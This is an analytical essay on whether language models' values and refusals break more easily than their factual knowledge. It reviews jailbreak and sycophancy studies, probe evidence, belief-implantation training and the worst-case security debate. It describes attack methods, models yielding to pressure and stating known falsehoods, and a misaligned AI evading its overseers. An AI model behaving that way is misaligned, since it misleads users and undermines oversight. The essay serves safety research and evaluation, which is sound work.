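Zaremba and colleagues tested conduct in their attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, and let the attacker adapt. In one attack, another language model proposed an input, received the target's response, and tried again up to 25 times. The tests included arithmetic, harmful requests, and a set of OpenAI's own rules for model behavior, which the researchers chose because violations are easy to recognize.

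Longer reasoning protected the clear rules in much the same way as it protected arithmetic. But on harmful requests, the adaptive attacker succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the models reasoned.

The clear rules are the most informative case. They govern how a model should behave, so they belong with values rather than facts, but like arithmetic they have a definite standard for failure. This suggests that how much reasoning helps depends on how ambiguous the test is, not on whether it concerns facts or values.

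The harmful requests lacked such a standard. In one example, someone asked how people had plagiarized academic work in the past, and the model described common forms of plagiarism in general terms. The automated grader counted this as a failure, although nothing in the answer was illegal. The adaptive attacker exploited this by removing the harmful intent from a request but still asking for related information. The grader still compared the response with the original request, even though answering the new one might not break any rule. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies.

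In the same paper, forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview violate OpenAI's policies on subjects such as extremism and illegal behavior. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning can therefore help a model resist attacks on its values, at least when people check whether an attack has produced a violation.

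The comparison between arithmetic and harmful requests was also unequal in how much of the prompt the attacker controlled. With harmful requests, the attacker wrote the whole prompt, while with arithmetic the attacker wrote only a section marked to be ignored. That would make arithmetic easier to defend even if facts and values were equally robust. But attackers on the clear rules had the same freedom as those making harmful requests, so this difference can't explain why reasoning helped with the clear rules but not with harmful requests.

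Caution is still warranted because OpenAI's rule set is internal, and its rules may have been simpler as well as clearer. The arithmetic attacks are also an odd test of knowledge, because many of them gave the model an excuse to write a different number and didn't try to convince it that the sum was wrong. They tested whether the model would follow the instruction to ignore the attacker as much as whether it could add.

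Models' arithmetic also fails against an attacker with enough access. In one test, the researchers replaced part of the input text with strings of numbers that they optimized using the model's weights. When they set no limit on the size of these numbers, the attack's success rate quickly approached 100%. Since some leading models also fail on flagrant requests, ambiguity probably explains only part of the apparent weakness of values.

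### What newer models show

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to Kim and Flanigan's. The researchers gave six models about 3,100 questions with a right answer and about 3,100 without one, including everyday moral dilemmas and questions about cultural attitudes. Each model was given the same kinds of hint, either a user's guess or a suggestion from a Stanford professor. All of the models followed the hints more often on the questions without a right answer. This is weak evidence that values are fragile, because deferring to someone is more reasonable when no answer is clearly better. The models also followed the hints more often on factual questions they had initially got wrong.

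Feng and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step usually made it less likely to follow a hint. But in Kim and Flanigan's experiment, reasoning limited to a sentence or two raised the flip rate from 37% to 51% on moral questions and from 32% to 47% on factual ones. GPT-4o did even worse on moral questions in a follow-up without the limit. It is unclear why the two studies conflict. Zaremba and colleagues' results may not carry over to models like GPT-4o, because the o1 models were built to reason at length before they answer.

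Huang and Zhang (2026) ran the closest thing to a matched test on recent models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They used the same lines of pushback on 240 short moral stories and on an arithmetic task that required following two counters through a simple program. To isolate the effect of the pressure, they also ran each conversation without the pushback and subtracted the changes of answer that occurred in this control. They tested eleven models on the moral stories and six of those on the arithmetic task.

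Some models changed their answers more in arithmetic, and others more on the moral stories. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer more often than in the control, by 13 percentage points on the moral stories and about 70 points in arithmetic. The same pressure had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash in arithmetic, but its effect was more than 60 points larger on moral stories where they were unsure. Claude Opus 5 held firm on the moral stories even when it was unsure, but there are no arithmetic results for it.

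The effect also depended heavily on how certain the model was. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times without pressure to see how often the answer varied. Averaged over ten models, the confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the uncertain questions than on those where all 21 answers agreed.

Claude Sonnet 5's moral judgments can look more or less robust than its arithmetic, depending on which moral stories are counted. The opinion moved the model by 46 points in arithmetic and by an average of 26 points on the moral stories, but by 92 points on the ten moral stories where it was least certain.

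A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback on arithmetic by recalculating. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70–91% under most of the polite pushback lines, and about nine in ten of those recalculations reached the right answer. It gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Being able to check an answer may be an important defense for some facts, but most moral questions can't be checked by calculation.

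### How much certainty explains

Other studies of moral questions also find that unclear cases are easier to shift. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a dilemma affected ambiguous cases most, and that models changed their answers more often on dilemmas where those answers already varied between repeated runs. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, irrelevant passages, such as a description of a bad smell, to moral choices. In most models, the passages shifted choices more in hard dilemmas than in clear cases. But even in clear cases, unpleasant passages reduced one small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral action by about 30 percentage points.

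In some experiments on facts, a model's certainty is a much poorer guide to whether it will keep its answer under pushback. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B gave in on 52.3% of a set of medical questions, and on 48.9% of those where it had shown no uncertainty. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change, with a median score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 could abandon an answer after stating 98.9% confidence in it.

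It makes sense to match questions on certainty, because certainty sometimes has a very large effect on how easily answers flip. But this won't remove every such difference, and it isn't yet known whether matching would remove the one between facts and values.

### How to run a properly matched test

A matched test needs factual questions and value-laden requests that one model handles equally well before any attack. Researchers could present each item many times and keep those with similar rates of proper responses. For items with two possible responses, Huang and Zhang measure uncertainty as

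$$u=1-|2\hat p-1|$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of tries that give one of the two. A value of 0 means that the response never changed, and 1 means an even split. Twenty-one identical responses are still compatible with up to a 13% chance of the other response on each try. Ruling out a chance as small as 1% would take about 300 tries. That precision matters here, because leading models refuse almost all plain, flagrant requests. The right comparison for such a refusal is a fact the model almost never gets wrong, such as the capital of France, and not a graduate-level science question.

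The value-laden items should test what a model does, not just which option it calls moral. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows one way to do this. It measures how a system responds to a plain harmful prompt, then whether the response gets worse when an attack transforms the same prompt. The factual items could also have plain and attacked versions. Both sets of items should use the same question format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points.

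It is harder to give the attacker the same freedom in tests of facts and tests of values. A recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous inside a short story, but a character saying that Sydney is Australia's capital doesn't show that the model is wrong about geography, so fiction is a fair way to attack a refusal but not a fact. One solution is to let the attacker write everything except the last message, which must be the original question or request in plain words. Tan and colleagues' repeated checks work much like this. This rule excludes jailbreaks that disguise the request itself, so researchers would need to study those separately.

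Scoring must be equally clear for facts and values. Rules that a simple program can check, such as never revealing a stored password, would make the values half of the test as easy to score as arithmetic. But a password rule is a very limited example of a value, so a second set of flagrantly harmful requests, with experts judging the responses, would show whether the results extend to the values people care about most. Researchers should also estimate how often the judges make mistakes on each half, because small error rates add up over many attempts.

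The test should also apply pressure in both directions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that its peers disagreed with its answers to yes-or-no questions on subjects such as green energy. When the model started with "yes", its answers about values were hard to overturn, but it readily adopted the same values when it started with "no". For attitudes, the pattern was reversed. A test that pushed only toward "no" could therefore rank the stability of values and attitudes differently from one that pushed only toward "yes". The test should also include good corrections, so that a model can't get a high score by never changing its answers.

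Tests of facts and tests of values each need attacks designed for them. Liang and colleagues found that a method that works well against refusals can be nearly useless for inducing factual errors. Replaying known jailbreaks on geography questions would therefore make a model's knowledge look more robust than it is. Jailbreakers also have the advantage of reusing tricks that other people spent years discovering. A fair test would give factual attackers a similar opportunity to develop methods, or at least count the effort spent on discovering attacks of both kinds.

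### Measuring the cost of an attack

Success rates alone don't show how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose plotting the attacker's success against the computing power used, which gives what they call a risk-compute curve. After a limit of $\lambda$ queries to the model on each of $N$ items, the success rate is

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{item } i \text{ breaks within } \lambda \text{ queries}]$$

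The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for an item that breaks and 0 for one that doesn't. Let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average computation spent per item by that point, where the attacker stops working on an item once it breaks. The curve plots $\hat R(\lambda)$ against $\bar C(\lambda)$. One useful summary is the computation needed to break half the items:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}$$

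If the attack breaks fewer than half of the items within the allowed budget, the researchers record the required budget as infinite. They use this measure on refusals and facts to estimate $B_v$ and $B_k$, the budgets needed to break half of a model's proper refusals and half of its correct answers. These are upper estimates, since a better attack might need a smaller budget.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, but their results show why the choice of attack matters. Getting Qwen 2.5 7B to comply with half the requests took about 23 trillion operations per request with ready-made templates, 39 trillion with a language model rewriting the prompt, and 400 trillion with an optimized string of text. A study that used only optimized strings would overestimate the computation needed for a jailbreak by a factor of about seventeen.

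The effect of a defense can also depend on the attack. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training took somewhat more computation to break with templates or rewriting. But optimized text, which never succeeded on as many as half the requests to the original model, reached that level on the version with extra training after 189 trillion operations. A matched test should therefore try several attacks on both facts and values, and compare the successful attacks that use the least computation on each.

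Measuring the computation an attack uses needs some care when facts are involved. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the computation that a judge model uses to score each answer. A script can check a sum with almost no computation, so including the judge would make values look harder to break merely because they are harder to score. Computation also leaves out human effort and the risk of getting caught, and companies don't publish how much computation their models use per reply. For commercial models, the number of queries, the price and the hours of human work would be more practical measures.

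### What each side should predict

If values are less robust than knowledge, breaking refusals should still cost less than breaking facts after this matching, for most models and even for flagrant requests and clear rules. Soares's view that good behavior won't keep pace with skill also suggests that the gap should widen as models become more capable. If an attacker could break a model's clear safety rules for a few dollars, but could not break equally certain facts after spending thousands on adapted methods, that would be strong evidence for this view.

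If the gap between facts and values comes mainly from measurement, it should take similar effort to make a model abandon a fact as a value when the items are matched. The effort should vary far more within each kind of item than between the two. Models should abandon obscure facts and vague rules easily, and well-known facts and clear rules should be much harder to dislodge. Attacks designed to cause factual errors should also work much better than the scripted ones that most studies have used.

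Zaremba and colleagues' account predicts that clear rules should be about as hard to break as arithmetic, and that more reasoning should protect both. Vague rules should stay easy to break however long a model reasons. If clear rules were much easier to break than equally certain facts, ambiguity would not fully explain the difference.

It is also possible that neither side is right about models in general. Tan and colleagues created a large gap in favor of safety with a little training, and Huang and Zhang found gaps in both directions among recent models. The relative effort needed to break a model's facts and its refusals might therefore depend mainly on what its developer trained for. That seems most likely on present evidence, although none of these experiments compared the effort needed to break equally certain facts and refusals.

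Matching factual and moral items may remove what makes values fragile, since real moral rules are often vague, models may be less certain about them, and no calculation can settle them. Researchers should therefore also report results for ordinary, unmatched items, which would show whether a model's values are easier to break than its knowledge in practice. Results for the matched items would show whether they would still be easier to break if the rules were clearer and the model's judgments more certain.

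## What remains in the model when its answers fail

A matched test of knowledge and values would score what a model says and does for both. But people who call a model's knowledge robust often mean that the facts are still stored in the network, even when the model answers wrongly. When they call its values fragile, they mean that its behavior changed. Judging knowledge by what is stored and values by behavior would favor knowledge even if attacks did exactly the same damage to both.

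A model holds a fact or a judgment if the information is still inside the network in a form that could shape its answer. It expresses the fact or judgment if its answer or action reflects it. Suppose an attack makes a model fail on a share $e$ of items, and the model still holds the right content in a share $h$ of those failures. Depending on what the tester counts, the failure rate is

$$F_{\text{expressed}}=e\qquad\text{or}\qquad F_{\text{held}}=e(1-h)$$

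Suppose an attack breaks 20% of a model's factual answers and 20% of its refusals, and in 86% of each set of failures the model still holds the underlying fact or value ($h = 0.86$). The two are equally robust. But a tester who counts every broken refusal as a failure, and counts a wrong answer only if the model no longer holds the fact, will report failure rates of 2.8% for facts and 20% for refusals.

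### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

To find what information a model holds, researchers examine its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, did this with Minerva-7B-Instruct, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. They put a false version of each of 25 simple facts, such as which city is the capital of France, into five kinds of Italian prompt. Minerva failed on 29 of the 125 prompts (23.2%) but correctly answered all 20 control prompts, which had true premises.

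Eighteen of the 29 errors came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The other four framings, which included an invented source and an appeal to what everyone believes, caused between one and four errors each. Most of the prompts in the paper's appendix that take the falsehood for granted ask about something else, such as a population or a date, although Davide and Collovà write that all five framings invited a correction by asking for the true answer. Minerva may correct falsehoods mainly when someone asks it to. The researchers also interpret the result this way.

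Researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to check whether Minerva still contained the facts. The tool turns a layer's activations into a ranking of the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. In 25 of the 29 errors, the true answer ranked in the top ten of about 51,000 entries in the later layers, but it ranked first in only five.

A high rank may reflect only association. Leonardo's name could rank high because it often appears near "Mona Lisa", even if the model does not treat him as the painter. The lens also picked up rival painters' names early in the network when the question was about the painting. Davide and Collovà report no false-alarm rate for the lens, so it is hard to say how many of the 25 cases show more than association.

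Their intervention is better evidence. As Minerva generated its answers, they erased the part of its activations that corresponded to the false word. Minerva then gave the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases, according to two raters who didn't know which answers had been altered. Erasing a random part of the same size corrected none. This suggests that the right answer was still available in at least 11 cases, though the intervention also made three of the 25 answers worse.

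The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell prompts with false premises from prompts with true ones. The probe was 77% accurate at its best layer, but erasing the pattern it relied on restored none of the 25 answers. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they erased the pattern in later layers than the one where the probe worked best. Still, the result suggests that researchers can sometimes read a signal that the model doesn't use.

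Minerva is a single small model, and the lens works only for answers that are one entry in Minerva's vocabulary, which tend to be common names. When a model fails to answer a question about an obscure fact, it may well retain less of the answer.

### When the signal inside changes too

The truth does not always stay readable inside a model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers, the probe's readings flipped, and false answers looked true. A probe for ethical questions flipped in the same way, making this one of the few cases where the same pressure affected a model's internal signals for both facts and values.

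Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had picked up which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new factual probe that included opposite-day examples. They tested it on a scripted conversation in which the model came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. The probe's readings for basic science stayed roughly the same, and accuracy on those questions fell only from 99% to 95%. On questions about chakras, accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero and the probe's readings reversed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, and the smallest Gemma model barely changed.

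The researchers interpret this as role-play, because the readings swung back and forth when the model argued both sides of a debate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also found that giving a model a persona with an outdated worldview shifted its internal signals for truth, but only part of the way. A model can therefore keep representing basic facts correctly while both its answers and its activations change on the facts under discussion.

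Probes can also miss knowledge that a model expresses correctly in its answers. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial rewording makes true and false statements harder to separate inside a model, even on questions that it answers correctly. So a probe's failure to detect a fact doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

### Recognizing harm while complying

For values, the comparable question is whether a model still detects that a request is harmful while complying with it. If it does, the attack did not work by preventing the model from detecting the harm, which is how some people suspect jailbreaks work.

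Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmful requests that two Llama models refused with disguised versions that the models answered. They tracked the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that is strong when a model refuses. Successful attacks suppressed some attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, while others stayed active or became more active. In the middle layers, average activity under attack was 56% of its level for a plain harmful request in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3.

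The signal had weakened but was still useful. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads harm-related activity without extra training. On a set of attacks mixed with harmless requests, Gemma-2B's own refusals distinguished the two very poorly, with an F1 score of 0.27, while the detector scored 0.976 using the same model's activations. The analysis of attention heads has weaker support, because out of about 10,000 attack attempts, only 378 pairs of requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 met the researchers' conditions.

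A signal for refusing is also not quite the same as a judgment that something is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a distinct pattern for each, and finds that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal pattern without suppressing the harmfulness one. A LessWrong post with the same title describes a test in which the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern generally left it at no. The first result is more convincing than the second, because a refusal signal might itself promote the word "no".

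Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a model recognizes harm when it is already partway through a harmful answer. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply and trained a linear probe on the activations at that marker. Across several model families, the probe distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy.

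In the Llama model whose activations the researchers plotted, harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request and separated as the reply grew longer. The model may therefore have clearly recognized the harm only from the harmful text it had already written. Recognition that late would not show that the model knew what it was agreeing to.

Good probe scores can also mislead. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. They were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds, apparently because they had learned surface patterns. Zhang and colleagues' probe is less likely to have done so, because it did well on data sets it had not been trained on.

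Davide and Collovà also looked for signs that Minerva recognizes risk, using 124 pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words that made one of them risky. On 79 pairs, Minerva either complied with both prompts or refused both out of caution. Inside the network, it leaned significantly more toward caution on the risky prompts in only two of the 12 categories, flattery of the user's mistakes and disclosure of confidential information. The harm category had just four pairs, too few to draw a conclusion. The evidence that Minerva holds facts it fails to state is therefore stronger than the evidence that it recognizes risks it fails to act on, although the study tested the two with different prompts and measures.

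### Changing a model by further training

Unlike an attack through the prompt, further training changes a model's weights, so it can alter the model's knowledge and values as well as its answers.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news stories to a wrong law of gravity. They compared three methods:

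- Prompting gave the model a persuasive description of a world in which the claim was true.
- Direct editing altered the parts of the network associated with a particular fact.
- Synthetic-document training used 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for real knowledge. For the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, one related task was to write code for a smart oven.

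Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompting got the model to use false claims in its work, but it often abandoned them when another model argued against them or when told to rely on what it really believed. Most beliefs from synthetic documents survived both challenges. They also survived longer reasoning in a second model, Qwen3-32B, which in one case acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

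The most implausible claims were the exception. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could still identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it, so the training had not erased its knowledge of the real law.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the prompted falsehoods as true, just like the ones from synthetic documents, even though the model abandoned the prompted ones when challenged. A stricter probe, tested on a smaller Llama model, distinguished most implanted falsehoods from real facts, but not the most plausible ones from synthetic documents. A model's behavior when challenged therefore seems to be a better test of what it believes than a single reading of its activations.

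But implanted beliefs do not always affect a model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that, in early experiments with a similar method, models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly but often showed no sign of it in other tasks.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of further training, even on harmless examples, can remove much of a model's trained tendency to refuse. Neither study implanted a false fact and removed a refusal in the same model with the same amount of training, so the two results don't establish that beliefs are harder to change than values. Slocum and colleagues also say that their experiments left out normative beliefs, such as beliefs about what is right.

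The two changes also differ in kind, since implanting a fact replaces one specific belief with another that the model must then defend, while removing refusals only weakens a general habit. A closer match to implanting a fact would be to use synthetic documents to teach a model that some harmful practice is acceptable, then see whether it defends that view in an argument. The factual counterpart to removing refusals would be training that makes a model careless about the truth in general.

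Models' recognition of harm does seem to survive further training. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless examples, Zhang and colleagues' method still caught more than 99% of harmful replies from Gemma 2. Training on harmful examples reduced this to about 90% for Gemma 2 and hardly affected the result for Llama 2. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* likewise reports that training models to accept harmful requests has little effect on the harmfulness pattern. If those probes measure what the researchers think they measure, further training can remove a refusal without removing the judgment of harm behind it.

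### Whether recognition counts as a value

One objection to counting that judgment as a robust value is that recognizing harm is different from caring about it. A con artist knows that fraud hurts people and commits it anyway. On this view, "this request could help someone build a weapon" is a fact about the request, and a model that recognizes this but still complies has kept its knowledge and failed to act on its values. The evidence from inside the network would then support the claim that values are less robust than knowledge.

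Some evidence suggests that this recognition can affect the model's behavior. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made models refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues also found, without using a probe, that inserting the marker for the assistant's turn often made a model stop and refuse. When Claude Sonnet 4's reply began with about 100 words or word fragments of harmful text, the model refused to continue less than 25% of the time. With the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a harmful opening five times as long. It seems more likely that the attack had blocked a tendency to refuse than that the model was indifferent.

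A blocked tendency is still a failure of value robustness, since the model did not act on it. Companies that run their own models can build a defense around the tendency, but it does not help once the harmful answer has gone out. The objection is therefore right about the score for values, but the same rule has to apply to facts. If a model gets no credit for recognizing harm when it complies, it should also get none for holding the name of the right city when it answers wrongly. Minerva's error rate is then 23.2%, regardless of what the lens shows.

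Counting what a model holds internally, as well as what it says, could also make its values look worse. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small models questions that the models often refused, such as the average IQ of people in a given country. The researchers used jailbreaks to get answers, and trained linear probes to predict those answers from the models' activations on a neutral sentence that named the country. For the IQ question, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the jailbroken answers exceeded 0.8. The probes also predicted, with some success, which of two occupations or countries a model would rank higher.

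The researchers did not treat the answers as true, and many of the questions have no reliable answer, but the models still held associations they had learned not to state. A tester who credits a complying model for recognizing harm should arguably also mark down a refusing model for the stereotypes it holds. Few people would judge a model's values that way, and with good reason, because the training was partly meant to teach models not to repeat stereotypes.

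### Whether a known falsehood is a failure of knowledge

The other argument is that when a model knows the truth but states a falsehood, the fault lies in its values, not its knowledge. Many errors that researchers count as failures of knowledge would then count as failures of honesty, which is one of the values developers try to instill.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. True statements do not count, even if they are misleading. One accepted sign that a model believes a fact is that it has done well on training data that it could only predict well by learning that fact.

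This closely fits some of the attacks on facts. In Dutta and colleagues' experiment, models had usually judged an invented film scene to be false before they agreed with a user who praised it. Those earlier answers show, without probes, that the models could tell the scene was false. Persuasion experiments that record only a changed answer cannot distinguish a model that now accepts the falsehood from one that is only agreeing with the user.

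*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the argument much further, claiming that training on human ratings teaches models to sound as if they know, because raters tend to prefer confident, polished answers to admissions of ignorance. On this account, a chatbot that invents a delivery date for a package it cannot track is doing what it was trained to do. But the chatbot doesn't know the right date, so it isn't stating something it knows to be false. At most it is pretending to know. If that counts as a failure of values, so does nearly every confident mistake, and hardly anything counts as a failure of knowledge.

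Even the narrower version of the argument can change a score enormously, depending on how a tester decides what the model knew. Minerva's 29 errors on 125 prompts show this:

| Evidence required that Minerva knew the answer | Failures of knowledge | Failures of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None: every error counts against knowledge | 29 (23.2%) | 0 |
| True answer ranked in the top ten | 4 (3.2%) | 25 (20.0%) |
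| True answer ranked first | 24 (19.2%) | 5 (4.0%) |
| True answer returned after the intervention | 18 (14.4%) | 11 (8.8%) |

Minerva's behavior is the same in every row, but it looks knowledgeable and dishonest under the top-ten rule and mostly ignorant under the rule that the answer must rank first.

Some of these errors may not be dishonest. A model that gives London's population and ignores the phrase "capital of France" has left a falsehood uncorrected but has not necessarily stated one. Role-play is also hard to classify. A user who announces that it is opposite day has asked for false answers and is not deceived by them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes the internal state of a model playing a persona as neither plainly honest nor plainly deceptive.

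The honesty argument is most convincing when a model has recently given the right answer, the user wants the truth, and the model says something else to please them. These errors are worth counting separately because giving the model more accurate information would not fix them.

Taken together, the two arguments nearly settle the comparison by definition. Under the first, recognizing harm counts as knowledge, and under the second, failing to state a known fact counts as a failure of values. Any failure to use what the model holds would then be a failure of values. An attack could hardly ever break a model's knowledge, because any error that left the truth inside the model would count against its honesty. The claim that values are less robust would be almost guaranteed to be true, and it could no longer be used to predict whether an attacker would find it easier to get a dangerous recipe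 or a wrong capital city. Scoring both knowledge and values by what the model expresses keeps that question open, and each score can be reported with the share of failures in which the model still held the right content.

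## Which standard matters for catastrophic risk

Even perfect measurements of how easily a model's knowledge and values break would not determine how much failure people can accept. A model that breaks a rule once in ten million conversations may be safe enough for one use and far too dangerous for another. The argument over which standard to apply began well before today's chatbots, with the question of whether AI developers should think like computer security engineers.

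### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe should be held to a worst-case standard. Programmers usually check that a system works on the inputs they expect. Someone with what Yudkowsky calls the security mindset assumes that whatever can go wrong will, and wants a strong argument that the system has no exploitable flaw. Nate Soares, who works at the same institute, gives the example of a program with a dozen small flaws, none serious in normal use. An intelligent attacker could find all twelve and chain them together into a break-in that would never happen by accident.

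Preparing for an attacker can make sense even for people who hope, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, to avoid building an AI that attacks anyone. Their colleague Scott Garrabrant thinks the problem comes from powerful search, whether or not it is hostile. A system that searches a vast number of options for the highest score tends to pick something strange and extreme. If one option in a billion exploits a loophole in the scoring, a weak search will almost never find it, but a strong search probably will.

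Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, rejected the comparison with computer security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. His main reason is that training has no adversary. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm won't adapt to defeat it, so the method should stay about that reliable. Pope thinks training an AI is more like raising a child, and the security mindset would be a terrible approach to parenting.

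Pope also denies that good values must survive every possible input. Torture or starvation could probably make any decent person do something awful, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. Decent people also try to stay out of such situations. Pope thinks the important question is whether an AI seeks or avoids inputs that would corrupt it. He saw weak signs of avoidance in ChatGPT and GPT-4, though he had to adjust his prompts to get them.

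He agrees with Yudkowsky that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but doesn't think the possibility of creating one makes training adversarial.

Pope's 99% is a share of training runs, not of conversations. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned model among twenty would be 18%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single misaligned model could do.

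### Bad luck and deliberate search

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two arguments for considering the worst case, which he says people often confuse, as he had himself. One is that something is optimizing against you, and the other is only that some of the possibilities you are choosing among are bad.

Suppose one possibility in a million is bad. A process that picks one at random is almost certainly safe. But an adversary who examines ten million random possibilities and can use any bad one, like a jailbreaker with ten million tries, is almost certain to succeed. Removing half of the bad possibilities halves the risk from the random pick but lowers the adversary's chance of success only to 99.3%.

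Shlegeris thinks both arguments apply to AI, but at different stages. Training isn't adversarial, so if half the models it might produce were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of getting one. For dangerous models that training might produce, he writes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all." But once a misaligned model exists, it will look for a way past its overseers, so blocking only some of its options achieves little.

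This distinction resolves part of the dispute, because Pope's argument is about training and Yudkowsky's is strongest for a capable misaligned AI that already exists. They still disagree about how likely training is to produce such an AI. A commenter on Pope's reply accepted that training involves no intent to trick anyone, but pointed out that it is still a search for programs that score well. Garrabrant's worry about loopholes therefore applies to training whenever the scoring is flawed.

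Worst-case assumptions can also be useful when nobody expects the worst case. Shlegeris notes that cryptographers assume someone is reading every message, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. For the same reason, testing a model with severe attacks can be worthwhile even if few people will ever attack it. The resulting failure rate is useful for improving the model but doesn't predict how much harm the model will cause.

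### Misuse and the attacker's cost

People who want a model's help with a weapon can choose their own inputs and keep trying. If each attempt costs $c$ and has an independent probability $p$ of working, the average cost of a first success is $c/p$. At $1 per attempt, cutting the success rate from 10% to 1% raises that cost from $10 to $100. The lower success rate would look like great progress on a benchmark, but an extra $90 would hardly deter someone serious about building a weapon.

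The developer needs to know whether a successful attack requires more expertise, time or other resources than a dangerous attacker has, or a greater risk of getting caught than they would accept. Risk-compute curves measure part of what an attack requires. Published attack success rates differ enormously between companies and are useful mainly as inputs to an estimate of these requirements.

How much failure is tolerable also depends on the crime. A scammer may need new help for every victim, so halving how often those requests succeed could prevent a lot of fraud. Instructions for a weapon need to leak only once, because people can copy them, so the easiest attack that produces correct instructions matters much more than the average attack. The danger also depends on how much those instructions add to what the attacker could find elsewhere.

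FAR.AI's researchers strongly advocate worst-case robustness. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could always trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade.

An attack that is hard enough now may not stay that hard. The researchers point to the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method introduced in 1975 and broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Attacks can also become easier because a defense stops working. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

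### When training does the searching

FAR.AI's researchers worry most about cases where an AI finds another AI system's errors through its own training. Developers often use one AI system to help train another. For example, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the training algorithm then adjusts the main model to get higher predicted ratings. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training will push the main model toward them, even if neither model is trying to deceive anyone.

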